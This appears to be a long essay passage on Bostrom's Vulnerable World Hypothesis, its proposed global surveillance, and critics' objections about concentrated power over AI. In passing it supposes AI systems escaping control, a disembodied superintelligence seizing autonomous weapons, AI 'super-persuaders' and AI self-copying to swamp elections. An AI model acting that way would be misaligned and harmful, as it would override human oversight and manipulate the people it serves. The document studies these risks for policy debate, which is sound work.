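The international project that Bostrom imagined in *Superintelligence* (2014) would have put only its scientists under surveillance. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, circulated in 2018 and published in the journal Global Policy in 2019, considered what it would take to watch everybody. It asked how civilization could survive an invention that made mass destruction easy. Most of its examples come from nuclear physics, biology and the climate. AI appears chiefly as one of several technologies that might set off an arms race, and as the software that would make universal surveillance affordable. Critics nevertheless read the paper as showing where the 2014 book led, because both works treat fear of a catastrophe as a reason to give somebody extraordinary power.

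### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and students would soon have worked it out anyway. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, a government would have closed the physics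 departments, seized glass and batteries, and executed people on the spot for having them, and many cities would still have been destroyed.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

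- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

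Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways an invention could do such damage.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
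|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people gain by doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
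| 0 | Inventors cause a disaster by honest mistake | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into another form of matter | More caution, if less cautious people do not follow |

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom thinks milder measures against Type 1 inventions are useful but incomplete. Governments cannot restrict materials that every household owns, and the threat of prison does not deter people who are willing to die. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how powerful the invention would be. One attacker might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers offsets a doubling of the invention's power, which is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so it would prevent catastrophe in roughly 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5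 percent, of cases.

The same kind of arithmetic explains why the police would have to be almost perfect:

cities destroyed = population × share who would try × share whom the police miss

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to destroy a city, whatever the penalty. With 7.7 billion people, roughly the population when he published the paper, that is at least 7,700 attackers. If police stopped 99 percent of them, the rest would still destroy 77 cities. To keep the loss below one city on average, police would have to miss fewer than one attacker in 7,700. If the weapon were a virus that could kill billions after a single release, they would have to stop every attacker.

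Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. As the recordings arrive, software interprets the wearer's hand movements and identifies nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches and listens, and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigator needs them.

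Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For 7.7 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which was under 1 percent of 2019 output only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, it was slightly over 1 percent. Bostrom thought the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. His estimate does not include the loss of privacy.

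His other remedy, global governance, follows from the first. A country that refused to watch its own people could let one of them release a virus that killed people everywhere. Bostrom wrote that such a country would be a "delinquent member of the international community" even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Someone would have to be able to overrule it. He added that the hypothesis would in theory allow this to be a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on all the others in an emergency. The charge of concentrating power fits this remedy better than it fits the isolated project in his book, because the remedy works only if no country can opt out.

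### Proposal or thought experiment?

In his 2020 essay for Current Affairs, Benjamin Lee presented Bostrom's paper as a plan to monitor AI research and stop "nefarious actors" from developing superintelligence, and wrote that Bostrom left the downsides to a footnote. Neither description fits the version published in 2019. Its recommendations are mainly about biology. Bostrom says he will write almost nothing about the downsides because they are well known, but he then lists many. He writes that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could find everybody with unpopular beliefs, and people who knew they were on the record would become bland and guarded. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

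According to the footnote Lee quotes, the freedom tag's Orwellian name is intentional, as a reminder of all the ways the system could be used. Lee also quotes Bostrom telling Wired that he was "not sure every reader got the sense of irony". The irony explains the tone of the passage, but Bostrom could be ironic about the device's name and still think that the world may need it.

Bostrom gave a fuller answer to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In his summary of the paper, two features of the present world order leave it exposed to a black ball, and a general ability to withstand one would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, and ways of resolving the worst conflicts between states. On this account, he claims only that these measures would be necessary if people wanted that kind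 of safety.

The text largely supports him. He says that he has found a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and that he has not weighed them all. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* had called his plan a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a commenter pointed to his discussion of the downsides, the essay's author conceded the point and admitted to some sloppy language.

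But conditions are easily lost when a paper is meant to influence policy. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, pointed out that Bostrom published in a policy journal, with a box headed "Policy Implications". According to the box, a general ability to deal with inventions that would let anyone cause mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some scenarios would have to be in place before the invention exists. Bostrom also presented the idea in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. An official who read only the box would learn that surveillance might be necessary and that narrower measures offer partial protection, but would find nothing about despots. Lee had similarly complained that the many uses of words such as "possibly" and "may" in *Superintelligence* protected Bostrom from criticism, while frightened readers soon stopped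 noticing them.

### Who would be watched, and by whom?

Lee's more important objection is that Bostrom had little interest in how the police and the courts treat different groups of people. Even if everyone wore a tag, software and officers would still decide whom to investigate. In an endnote, Bostrom considers a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. He also expects that, after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but he does not ask who those innocent people would be. A list of potential mass murderers compiled in a panic would probably be no fairer than the Chicago police's list or the risk scores used in American courts.

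Bostrom pays more attention to who would do the watching. Software and human supervisors would monitor the officers. Alternatively, the system could send an anonymous recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating. He also suggests what he calls structured transparency, in which the system cannot operate unless several independent parties give permission. These safeguards are much better than the single channel of communication in his book. But they conflict with his reason for building the system in advance, which is that people might have only days or hours between learning of a dangerous invention and needing to stop its use. Nobody can examine much evidence in an hour, and a government that wanted to bypass the other parties could say there was no time to ask them.

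Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so their criticism came from within the field. They expected governments to abuse emergency powers because governments have often done so. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the act became the basis for much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its missiles. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead.

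Cremer and Kemp also argued that such powers often fail to make people safer. They cited a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This may be partly because leaders use more powers when a disaster is going badly in ways the researchers did not measure. Cremer and Kemp added that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. The panopticon would be far more thorough than any American program and might succeed where those programs failed, but their record suggests that a public can give up privacy and gain little safety.

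Their best objection is that the people running the surveillance may be the ones who most need to be watched. Armies, large technology companies and powerful states often create the most dangerous technologies, and they also control the means of surveillance. A freedom tag might catch a student brewing a virus in a kitchen, but a government developing the same virus as a weapon would be running the monitoring stations. Bostrom concedes part of this. He thinks stronger policing at home might worsen conflict between states, and that only global governance could deal with that conflict. In another endnote he imagines rulers whose AI police can suppress any resistance and whose robots have replaced their workers, so that killing much of the population no longer threatens their hold on power. He thinks such rulers would usually have less reason to kill, because they would be both secure and rich,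 but the people they ruled would still have no means of removing them.

### Longtermism and *The Precipice*

Émile Torres, who had once published a book defending longtermism, turned against it in two essays in 2021. Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is among the most important moral tasks today. Its supporters reason that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that present choices can affect their lives. A stronger version holds that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is expected to have the best effects on the far future.

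In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres attacked the arithmetic behind the stronger version. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill had written that, if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives:

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

In *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres feared that a politician who believed in it could excuse almost any atrocity for the sake of a tiny gain in safety, and noted that Bostrom wanted to keep preemptive violence and a global surveillance system available as options.

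The case for the panopticon does not depend on this arithmetic. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold well below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the people alive, and somebody who cared only about their own children might wear a surveillance tag to save their city. Torres's objection therefore applies more directly to other parts of Bostrom's work. It would apply here if a government used surveillance meant for a clear and present danger against a minute risk to people in the distant future.

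In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Avital Balwit, who co-wrote *Aligned with Whom?*, accused Torres of quoting Bostrom selectively. Bostrom had written that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but Torres left out the opening words, which limited the claim to standard utilitarians. Balwit also pointed out that longtermists count a worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe if surveillance makes it impossible to escape, which means longtermism can be a reason to oppose global surveillance as well as to support it.

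The danger of such ideas also depends on who listens to them. In *Remarks about longtermism*, an employee of Bostrom's institute thought Torres had greatly exaggerated the movement's influence. Cremer and Kemp had some evidence of influence, since a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had referred to Ord. This shows that longtermists had access to governments, but neither the Secretary-General nor Johnson had proposed a freedom tag.

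Torres cited *The Precipice* for its estimates of risk and its description of humanity's "vast and glorious" potential, and Cremer and Kemp examined it more closely. Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before it begins a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp replied that people cannot protect their potential before deciding what it is. Almost everybody would agree to prevent extinction, but a plan to slow technology down looks safe to some people and catastrophic to others. They also asked who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" should steer humanity to safety, and criticized him for recommending research on aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

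They disputed Ord's claim that giving up further technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks", such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. His best guess is that the natural risk of extinction is no more than about 0.05 percent a century. At that rate, humanity could expect to last 200,000 years (1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000 centuries). Destruction is certain only on the very long timescale that longtermists use, and people would have plenty of time to change their minds about giving up progress.

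Cremer and Kemp attribute the plan for mass surveillance to Bostrom, not to Ord. In *The Precipice*, Ord is wary of a world government with a single point of control, because it could lock in bad values or a global tyranny. He would prefer the fewest binding international rules that could stop one or two countries from endangering everybody, perhaps set out in a kind of constitution for humanity, with funding and means of enforcement. He also suggests exploring new international institutions, and asks whether recklessly putting humanity at risk of extinction should be an international crime. This would concentrate much less power than Bostrom's remedies. But a rule against engineering a deadly virus is useless unless inspectors can find the laboratory. If the laboratory could fit in a garage, even the fewest rules that would work might be very intrusive.

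Cremer and Kemp would leave such choices to the public. They complained that a small and unusual group was defining the risks for everybody else. In one survey, for instance, only 23.6 percent of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad category that includes utilitarians. They wanted citizens' assemblies to consider any policy meant to reduce existential risk, and ordinary citizens to approve it before it took effect. This would give people outside the field a veto, which none of the four books offered them. But it might not stop the panopticon. An elected Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom is probably right that voters who had just seen several cities destroyed would demand surveillance. An assembly would be a better safeguard if it met before the emergency, while people were calm enough to consider what a later government might do with a surveillance system.

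### Weighing surveillance against tyranny

As an argument, the dispute runs:

1. Some future invention may allow a few people, or even one, to devastate civilization.
2. If so, only near-total surveillance in every country could reliably stop them.
3. A government with that much surveillance could find and crush any opposition before it grew.
4. Surveillance introduced to prevent devastation could therefore make a tyranny permanent.
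5. So anybody deciding whether to build the system has to compare the danger it would remove with the danger it would create.

Cremer and Kemp reject the second step, arguing that the world could decide not to develop the most dangerous technologies. A 1976 convention against changing the weather for military purposes seems to have curtailed research on it. Bostrom thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp answer that he has simply defined the safer path as a disaster. But Bostrom also favors restraint in particular fields, which narrows the disagreement. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needed to own the machines. If measures like these always prevented the development of a technology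 that could destroy civilization, global surveillance would be unnecessary. They would not help once a recipe for one using household materials was public, because the police would then have to look inside people's homes to enforce a ban.

For anyone who accepts the second step, a simple inequality shows what the comparison depends on. Leaving aside its everyday costs, surveillance does more good than harm if

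p × r × D > t × T,

where p is the chance of devastation without surveillance, r is the share of that danger it removes, D is how bad the devastation would be, t is the chance that surveillance leads to a permanent tyranny, and T is how bad the tyranny would be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 10 percent, r is 90 percent and t is 3 percent. If devastation and tyranny are equally bad, the comparison is 9 to 3 in favor of surveillance. But civilization could recover from many of the disasters that meet Bostrom's definition, and by assumption it could not recover from the tyranny. If the tyranny is ten times as bad, the comparison becomes 9 to 30 against. People who care most about the distant future therefore have the most reason to reject the panopticon, unless the invention threatens to kill everyone.

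Bostrom gives no estimate of either probability. He argues that a careful project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely, by taking the place of a hasty one that a frightened government would otherwise build. He also says some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

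In arguing for an early start, he considers who would build the system but gives less attention to who would inherit it. If no defense against the invention were ever found, the system would have to remain ready indefinitely. If the chance that a government that would never give it up took control of it were only 1 percent in each decade, the chance over 500 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent.

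## Whether the authors replied, and what they said later

When reviewers took the freedom tag for a policy, Bostrom told journalists what he had meant by it. It is harder to find any of the four authors answering a critic so directly about who owns and commands AI. But criticism can have several outcomes:

- The book already contains an answer, which the critic missed or found inadequate.
- The author replies to a named critic.
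- An ally replies on the author's behalf.
- The author takes up the point in later work, with or without crediting anybody.
- The author says nothing.

A critic can claim to have had an effect only if the author replies directly or credits the critic with a later change. An answer that was already in the book when it was published was not a response to its reviewers. It is hardest to establish that an author never replied, because authors also answer critics in lectures, private letters and conversation.

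### Lanier and Lawrence on who profits from data

In November 2014, a few months after *Superintelligence* came out, the website Edge published Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* and invited comments on it. The site's editor presented Bostrom's book as part of the background, though Lanier named only Musk and Stephen Hawking. Lanier (2014) argued that believing machines are independent beings hides the people whose work the machines depend on, and his main example was automatic translation.

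For three decades researchers had tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s researchers at IBM and elsewhere had more success by matching phrases in a new document against a huge collection of human translations. Slang and current events change daily, so the companies that run such services keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who don't know about it and aren't paid. The translators' earnings fall even though the service could not work without them. Lanier compared this to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god while the priests benefit.

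He also imagined cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it would make little difference whether terrorists, bored teenagers or an AI had sent them, because the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He called talk of runaway algorithms "a way of avoiding the profoundly uncomfortable political problem" of stopping people from using such things to do harm.

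Russell was one of eighteen people whom Edge listed as respondents. In a passage that CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) quotes, he wrote that nobody needs to prove AI will end the world, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". His own argument was partly mathematical. Suppose a system controls n variables and has to maximize an objective that depends on only k of them:

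maximize f(x₁, …, x_k), where k < n.

Because f does not depend on the remaining n − k variables, the system will often set them to extreme values. If people care about one of them, the result may be terrible.

Lanier's translators fit this formula well, since their livelihoods are among the variables left out if f is the profit from a translation service. But Russell did not apply it to them. He wanted AI researchers to change the goal of their field from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and regulating basic research seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He cited the fact that commercial investment was outstripping academic research as a reason to expect rapid progress. In his comment, he was answering people who thought superintelligence was impossible or harmless, and he did not discuss who should be paid for the data or who should control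 the drones.

MIRI, an ally, also replied within days. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), it complained that some participants had misunderstood the standard case for AI risk and had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*. That was a reasonable complaint about anyone who misstated Bostrom's premises, but Lanier's point about translators does not depend on them.

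Neil Lawrence (2015), then professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, made a similar argument about power in *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy*, published in The Guardian in March 2015. He began with the Bank of St George in Genoa, which became one of the most powerful institutions in Europe by accumulating other people's money. He thought companies were now gaining the same kind of power by accumulating data. A loyalty card, a text message or a web search reveals little alone, but someone who links them can learn about a person's health, personality and spending plans.

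The comparison with the bank also shows that customers have lost control of what they hand over. Christopher Columbus owned the money in his account and could take it out, but a customer who left an internet company in 2015 had no general right to make it delete the data it already held on them. Lawrence pointed out that people also give away information about their families, since sharing their own genome reveals part of their children's.

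He thought computers might eventually predict people's behaviour better than they could themselves. He understood Musk and Hawking to fear that machines would act on this knowledge by themselves, but he worried more about "humans with enhanced powers of data access", because most of history's problems seemed to have come from people and institutions with too much power. He proposed a right to withdraw one's data and a right to know which data had led to an algorithm's recommendation. European law has since given people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions, so at least part of what he wanted was practical.

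The 2015 article does not mention Bostrom. Lawrence criticised *Superintelligence* in 2016, and Bostrom's institute invited him to debate it. The invitation suggests that people there took him seriously, but it did not answer his argument about data. Bostrom could have replied that a machine able to predict everybody's behaviour would be dangerous whether a company controlled it or nobody did. Lawrence could have accepted that and still insisted on dealing with the company first, since it already existed.

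### Russell's other critics

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticized *Human Compatible* in The New York Times soon after it appeared. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, wrote that discussions of superhuman AI suffer from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She disagreed with Russell about what intelligence is, not about human power. A web search found no written reply by Russell, but Harris says in *Existential risk from AI*, an interview with Mitchell, that the two met on the Munk Debates podcast.

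Leslie's *Nature* review of Russell's book dealt with power. Leslie wanted to restrain AI's creators and considered superintelligence a false problem. Whether Russell ever answered him is uncertain. Russell did answer people who denied that superintelligence was dangerous, in a chapter of the book where he classed some of their arguments as deflection. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* is his 2019 adaptation of that chapter for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

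He also debated the psychologist Steven Pinker, another Edge respondent, on a Future of Life Institute podcast. According to the published timings, they spent about 42 minutes on whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, 15 on benefits and risks, and five on changes in society. None of the section headings is about who owns AI or gives it orders.

In 2016, three years before his own book came out, Russell defended Bostrom against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had asked other researchers that year when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent answered that it would take more than 25 years. He considered this beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" but was still worried.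 Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, but Bostrom had done so in a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic.

That reply is convincing, but the dispute was about dates and surveys. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. This is one of the few recorded personal exchanges between Bostrom and a critic.

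Russell came closer to the question of power in February 2020, when Alex Woodson interviewed him for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Russell said he had not heard "any pushback that holds together". He was talking about his proposal to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so the remark does not dismiss critics such as Leslie and Lee, who objected to other things.

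In the same interview he gave a strong argument about obedient machines in the wrong hands. He explained that lethal autonomous weapons are scalable. A computer that can add two numbers can add a billion pairs without anybody pressing a button each time, and a weapon that needs no human operator can likewise kill a billion people if it can find them. He thought such a weapon suited to "genocide, ethnic cleansing, or tyranny". This applies the argument about soldiers who refuse orders to a single technology, since a tyrant with a factory to make the weapons would no longer need thousands of people willing to kill.

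But Russell wanted to treat the weapons, as far as possible, "as a separate concern" from superintelligence. The weapons would not have to be clever enough to take over the world, and generals usually want weapons that only do what they are told. The separation makes sense from an engineering perspective, because misunderstanding orders is a different fault from carrying out murderous ones. Russell mentioned one connection, that a superintelligence without a body might take control of a fleet of such weapons. He did not mention that research into making machines more reliably obedient could also make the weapons more useful to a tyrant.

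Russell's work against these weapons was also close to what Lanier had asked for in 2014, a political effort to restrict the devices that do the killing, whoever or whatever directs them. It had made little progress. The talks in Geneva proceeded by consensus, and Russell named the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia as the main opponents of a treaty. He thought campaigners might have to turn to the United Nations General Assembly and public opinion instead.

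Russell also criticized companies. He said that self-driving car firms were more or less experimenting on the public with immature technology, and asked whether it was fair to do this without people's consent, "killing a few of them along the way". Leslie might have made the same criticism. But Russell spent most of the interview on machines with badly chosen objectives, and mentioned the misuse of AI in general as a "pitfall" on the way to a golden age.

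### Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on distribution and democracy

In an interview from about 2016, published as Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that *Superintelligence* had achieved its aim of getting the risk taken seriously, and that people now needed to start thinking about policies and "political critiques". He did not name any critics or discuss the power of companies, but he warned that if AI developers felt that others were portraying them as villains, they might unite in denying that there was any risk, which would make dialogue impossible.

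This may help explain why he wrote so little against AI companies. Someone who needs engineers to adopt safety methods has good reason not to insult their employers. But that also gives the people best placed to describe the dangers of AI a motive to soften their criticism of whoever is building it.

Bostrom also compared AI with nuclear weapons. He thought the main danger of nuclear weapons was deliberate use, whereas perhaps the biggest concern with superintelligence was that it might be very hard to make it do what people planned. He hoped for an AI that would be safe even if it escaped, because it was "fundamentally an extension of the human will". The phrase implies that humanity has a single will, but the critics were worried about some people using AI to impose their will on others.

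Bostrom took up this problem with two colleagues at his institute, Carrick Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who had answered Etzioni. They published *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* in 2016 and revised it in 2018. In it they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's political priorities, whatever those priorities were to begin with. The special circumstances of a world with superintelligence might be a reason for people to give economic equality more or less importance than they do now. If everyone raised its importance by the same amount, for instance, socialists and libertarians would both care more about equality than before but still disagree about how much it matters.

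The method lets them discuss politics without first settling which ideology is right. But they want to be roughly neutral between the views and private interests of "influential actors", which is an odd starting point for anyone worried about people without influence. They partly make up for it by restating the argument from *Superintelligence* that everyone who bears the risk should share in the gains, this time with the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI.

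Bostrom and colleagues write much more about concentrated wealth and power than Bostrom had in 2014. In the extreme case, they note, a single nation, organization or person could own and control everything. They do not predict this, but they describe four developments that could make extreme changes in wealth and power more likely:

- Machines replace workers, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who are fewer than the people who earn wages.
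- The first superintelligence gives whoever controls it a lead that nobody can overcome.
- Rapid change makes some investors and firms enormously rich and ruins others.
- Automated security and surveillance allow a regime to survive without the support of the public or the wider elite.

The last of these is the same argument about refusal, made seven years before Davidson and his co-authors published their report on AI-enabled coups. Bostrom and colleagues thank one of those co-authors, Rose Hadshar, for comments.

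They also argue that most people have reason to want power spread widely. Suppose somebody can choose between certain control over one life, their own, and a 10 percent chance of control over ten lives, with a 90 percent chance of no power at all. The expected number of lives is the same:

1 × 1 = 0.1 × 10 = 1.

Most people would take the certainty, because they value power over their own life far more than power over a stranger's. They should therefore support guaranteeing everybody a minimum of power, such as through inalienable rights. The argument resembles the one about galaxies in *Superintelligence* and has a similar weakness. It works for typical people, but the people most likely to command a superintelligence may be those who would enjoy controlling the other nine lives.

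They expect generosity with wealth to become cheap. Paying each of 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost $304 trillion. That would be only 5 percent of world output if output were about $6.1 quadrillion, 75 times its 2017 level at market exchange rates. They argue that in such a world, making sure the rich are not completely selfish matters more than how generous they are. They call this minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

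That would be an excellent outcome for a village girl in Azerbaijan, but would give her no control over whoever sent the money. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to achieve such an outcome. Many people with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful person or institution could be slightly generous. The two are equally good by the standard of epsilon-magnanimity. Tsegaye, who asked who would control the few, would see the second as a benevolent dictatorship.

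They also want "continuity", which means avoiding unnecessary concentration of wealth and unnecessary changes in who has it. Avoiding changes in who has wealth favours people who are already rich. They acknowledge in another footnote that a random exchange of fortunes would on average benefit the poor at the expense of existing elites. They answer that people who support redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, rather than a few poor people trading places with the rich.

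In discussing democracy, Bostrom and colleagues warn that an AI might become a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anybody into almost anything. A person's consent would then no longer show that a deal was fair, so they suggest that each person might need a qualified AI adviser, or an "AI guardian" to approve the transaction. Lawrence had feared that companies would know people better than people knew themselves. A guardian might protect people from such a company, but only if the company had not also built the guardian.

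Elections could also fail if AI systems had votes, because one could make a million copies of itself before polling day. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anybody who could afford copies buy an election. One option, given in a footnote, is to divide a voter's single vote among all its copies and descendants, so that copying would add no voting power.

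Bostrom and colleagues then reconsider why people should take part in politics. Participation brings more information into decisions and makes sure different interests count, and some people value it for its own sake. A superintelligence might gather the information better and predict what everybody wants without asking. If people's interventions only made the results worse, participation might come to seem "quaint and perverse". They present this as a possibility to examine and add that some existing principles may need more protection than usual.

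But they leave out one of the main purposes of voting, which is to remove a government that refuses to leave. Even if an AI predicts perfectly that voters want somebody else, the president can ignore the prediction. The paper names accountability among the principles that AI could undermine, but nothing in its final list of aims would protect it. The list includes speed and decisiveness, and allows the agency governing the transition to be "individual or collective". It also raises the possibility of a singleton or intensive global surveillance if nothing milder would prevent a catastrophe. A critic could reasonably conclude that by 2018 Bostrom had a much better account of concentrated power but was still prepared to accept a great deal of it.

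### From tech leaders to shareholders

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter declared that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilization must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". Russell signed it, as did Musk, himself an unelected tech leader, who started an AI company that year.

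The 2023 open letter from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute said that decisions about AI must not be delegated to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that could have come from Crawford or Cegłowski. In *Life 3.0* Tegmark had imagined a company taking over the world, but the Asilomar principles he promoted at the end of the book asked developers to behave well, whereas the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. The letter still objected mainly to tech leaders risking everyone's survival. Someone who thought AI could be controlled, but feared what its owners would do with it, would have wanted more than a six-month pause.

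Tegmark has kept roughly this emphasis. In an October 2024 essay he argued that the United States and its allies should not race China to build artificial general intelligence, mainly because nobody knew how to control it, so the winner would gain nothing. A year later his institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The requirement of public support is new and important, because even a company that proved its superintelligence would be perfectly obedient would still need that support to build it.

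Russell signed that statement too, and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which is consistent with his 2020 interview. He has become more willing to say that companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, but the risk he has in mind is still chiefly that machines will escape control. In a 2024 lecture called *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed the race between AI companies as one of the main developments since his book, which had said less about this problem of human incentives. But he too was concerned with how competition makes an accident more likely, rather than with what the winner might do to everyone else.

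Bostrom changed his position most on the design of institutions. In 2014 he had thought that a joint project of states might have to isolate its scientists from the world. In 2025 he proposed a model called open global investment, in which private companies would build artificial general intelligence and people all over the world could buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies, which would need stronger internal checks than usual. He compared this model favourably with a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory modelled on CERN.

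His proposal meets part of Goertzel's objection, since it does not reserve the work for a few government-approved scientists. It also gives foreigners a claim on the profits that is easier to enforce than a politician's promise. But most of the shares would go to people who are already rich, because they can afford more, and the girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing unless somebody bought her some. Shares also don't always give their owners a say in what a company does. Anthropic's founders, for example, planned to sell stock to the public in 2026 while keeping extra votes for themselves.

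### Did the critics change anybody's mind?

The table below gives the responses that bear on power, along with the better-known exchanges that do not. "None established" is weaker than silence.

| Author | Already in the book | Direct reply to critics | Reply by an ally | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Common good principle (2014) | To journalists, on surveillance; none established on companies | MIRI (2014, 2017); Dafoe and Russell (2016), not on power | Paper on openness (2017); policy paper (2016–2018); open global investment (2025) |
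| Tegmark | The Omegas and the Asilomar principles (2017) | None established | Scott Alexander, on the Asilomar conference (2017) | Open letter (2023); essay on the race with China (2024); statement on superintelligence (2025) |
| Russell | Chapters on misuse and on sceptics (2019) | Edge comment (2014) and debates with Pinker and Mitchell; none established on power | None established | Remarks on weapons and companies (2020); signed the letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025 |
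| Ord | Lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe (2020) | None established | Avital Balwit, on longtermism | Lecture on racing between companies (2024) |

Bostrom's explanations of his surveillance paper are the only clear case of one of the four answering criticism about power, and he clarified his position without changing it. The policy paper has a weaker link to the critics. Its acknowledgements include Miles Brundage, who had asked for more democratic governance of AI in his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, but give no details of his suggestions. The paper cites none of Goertzel, Cegłowski or Chiang. It cites Ryan Calo for a 2010 essay on privacy, not for the article in which he and Crawford complained about Bostrom.

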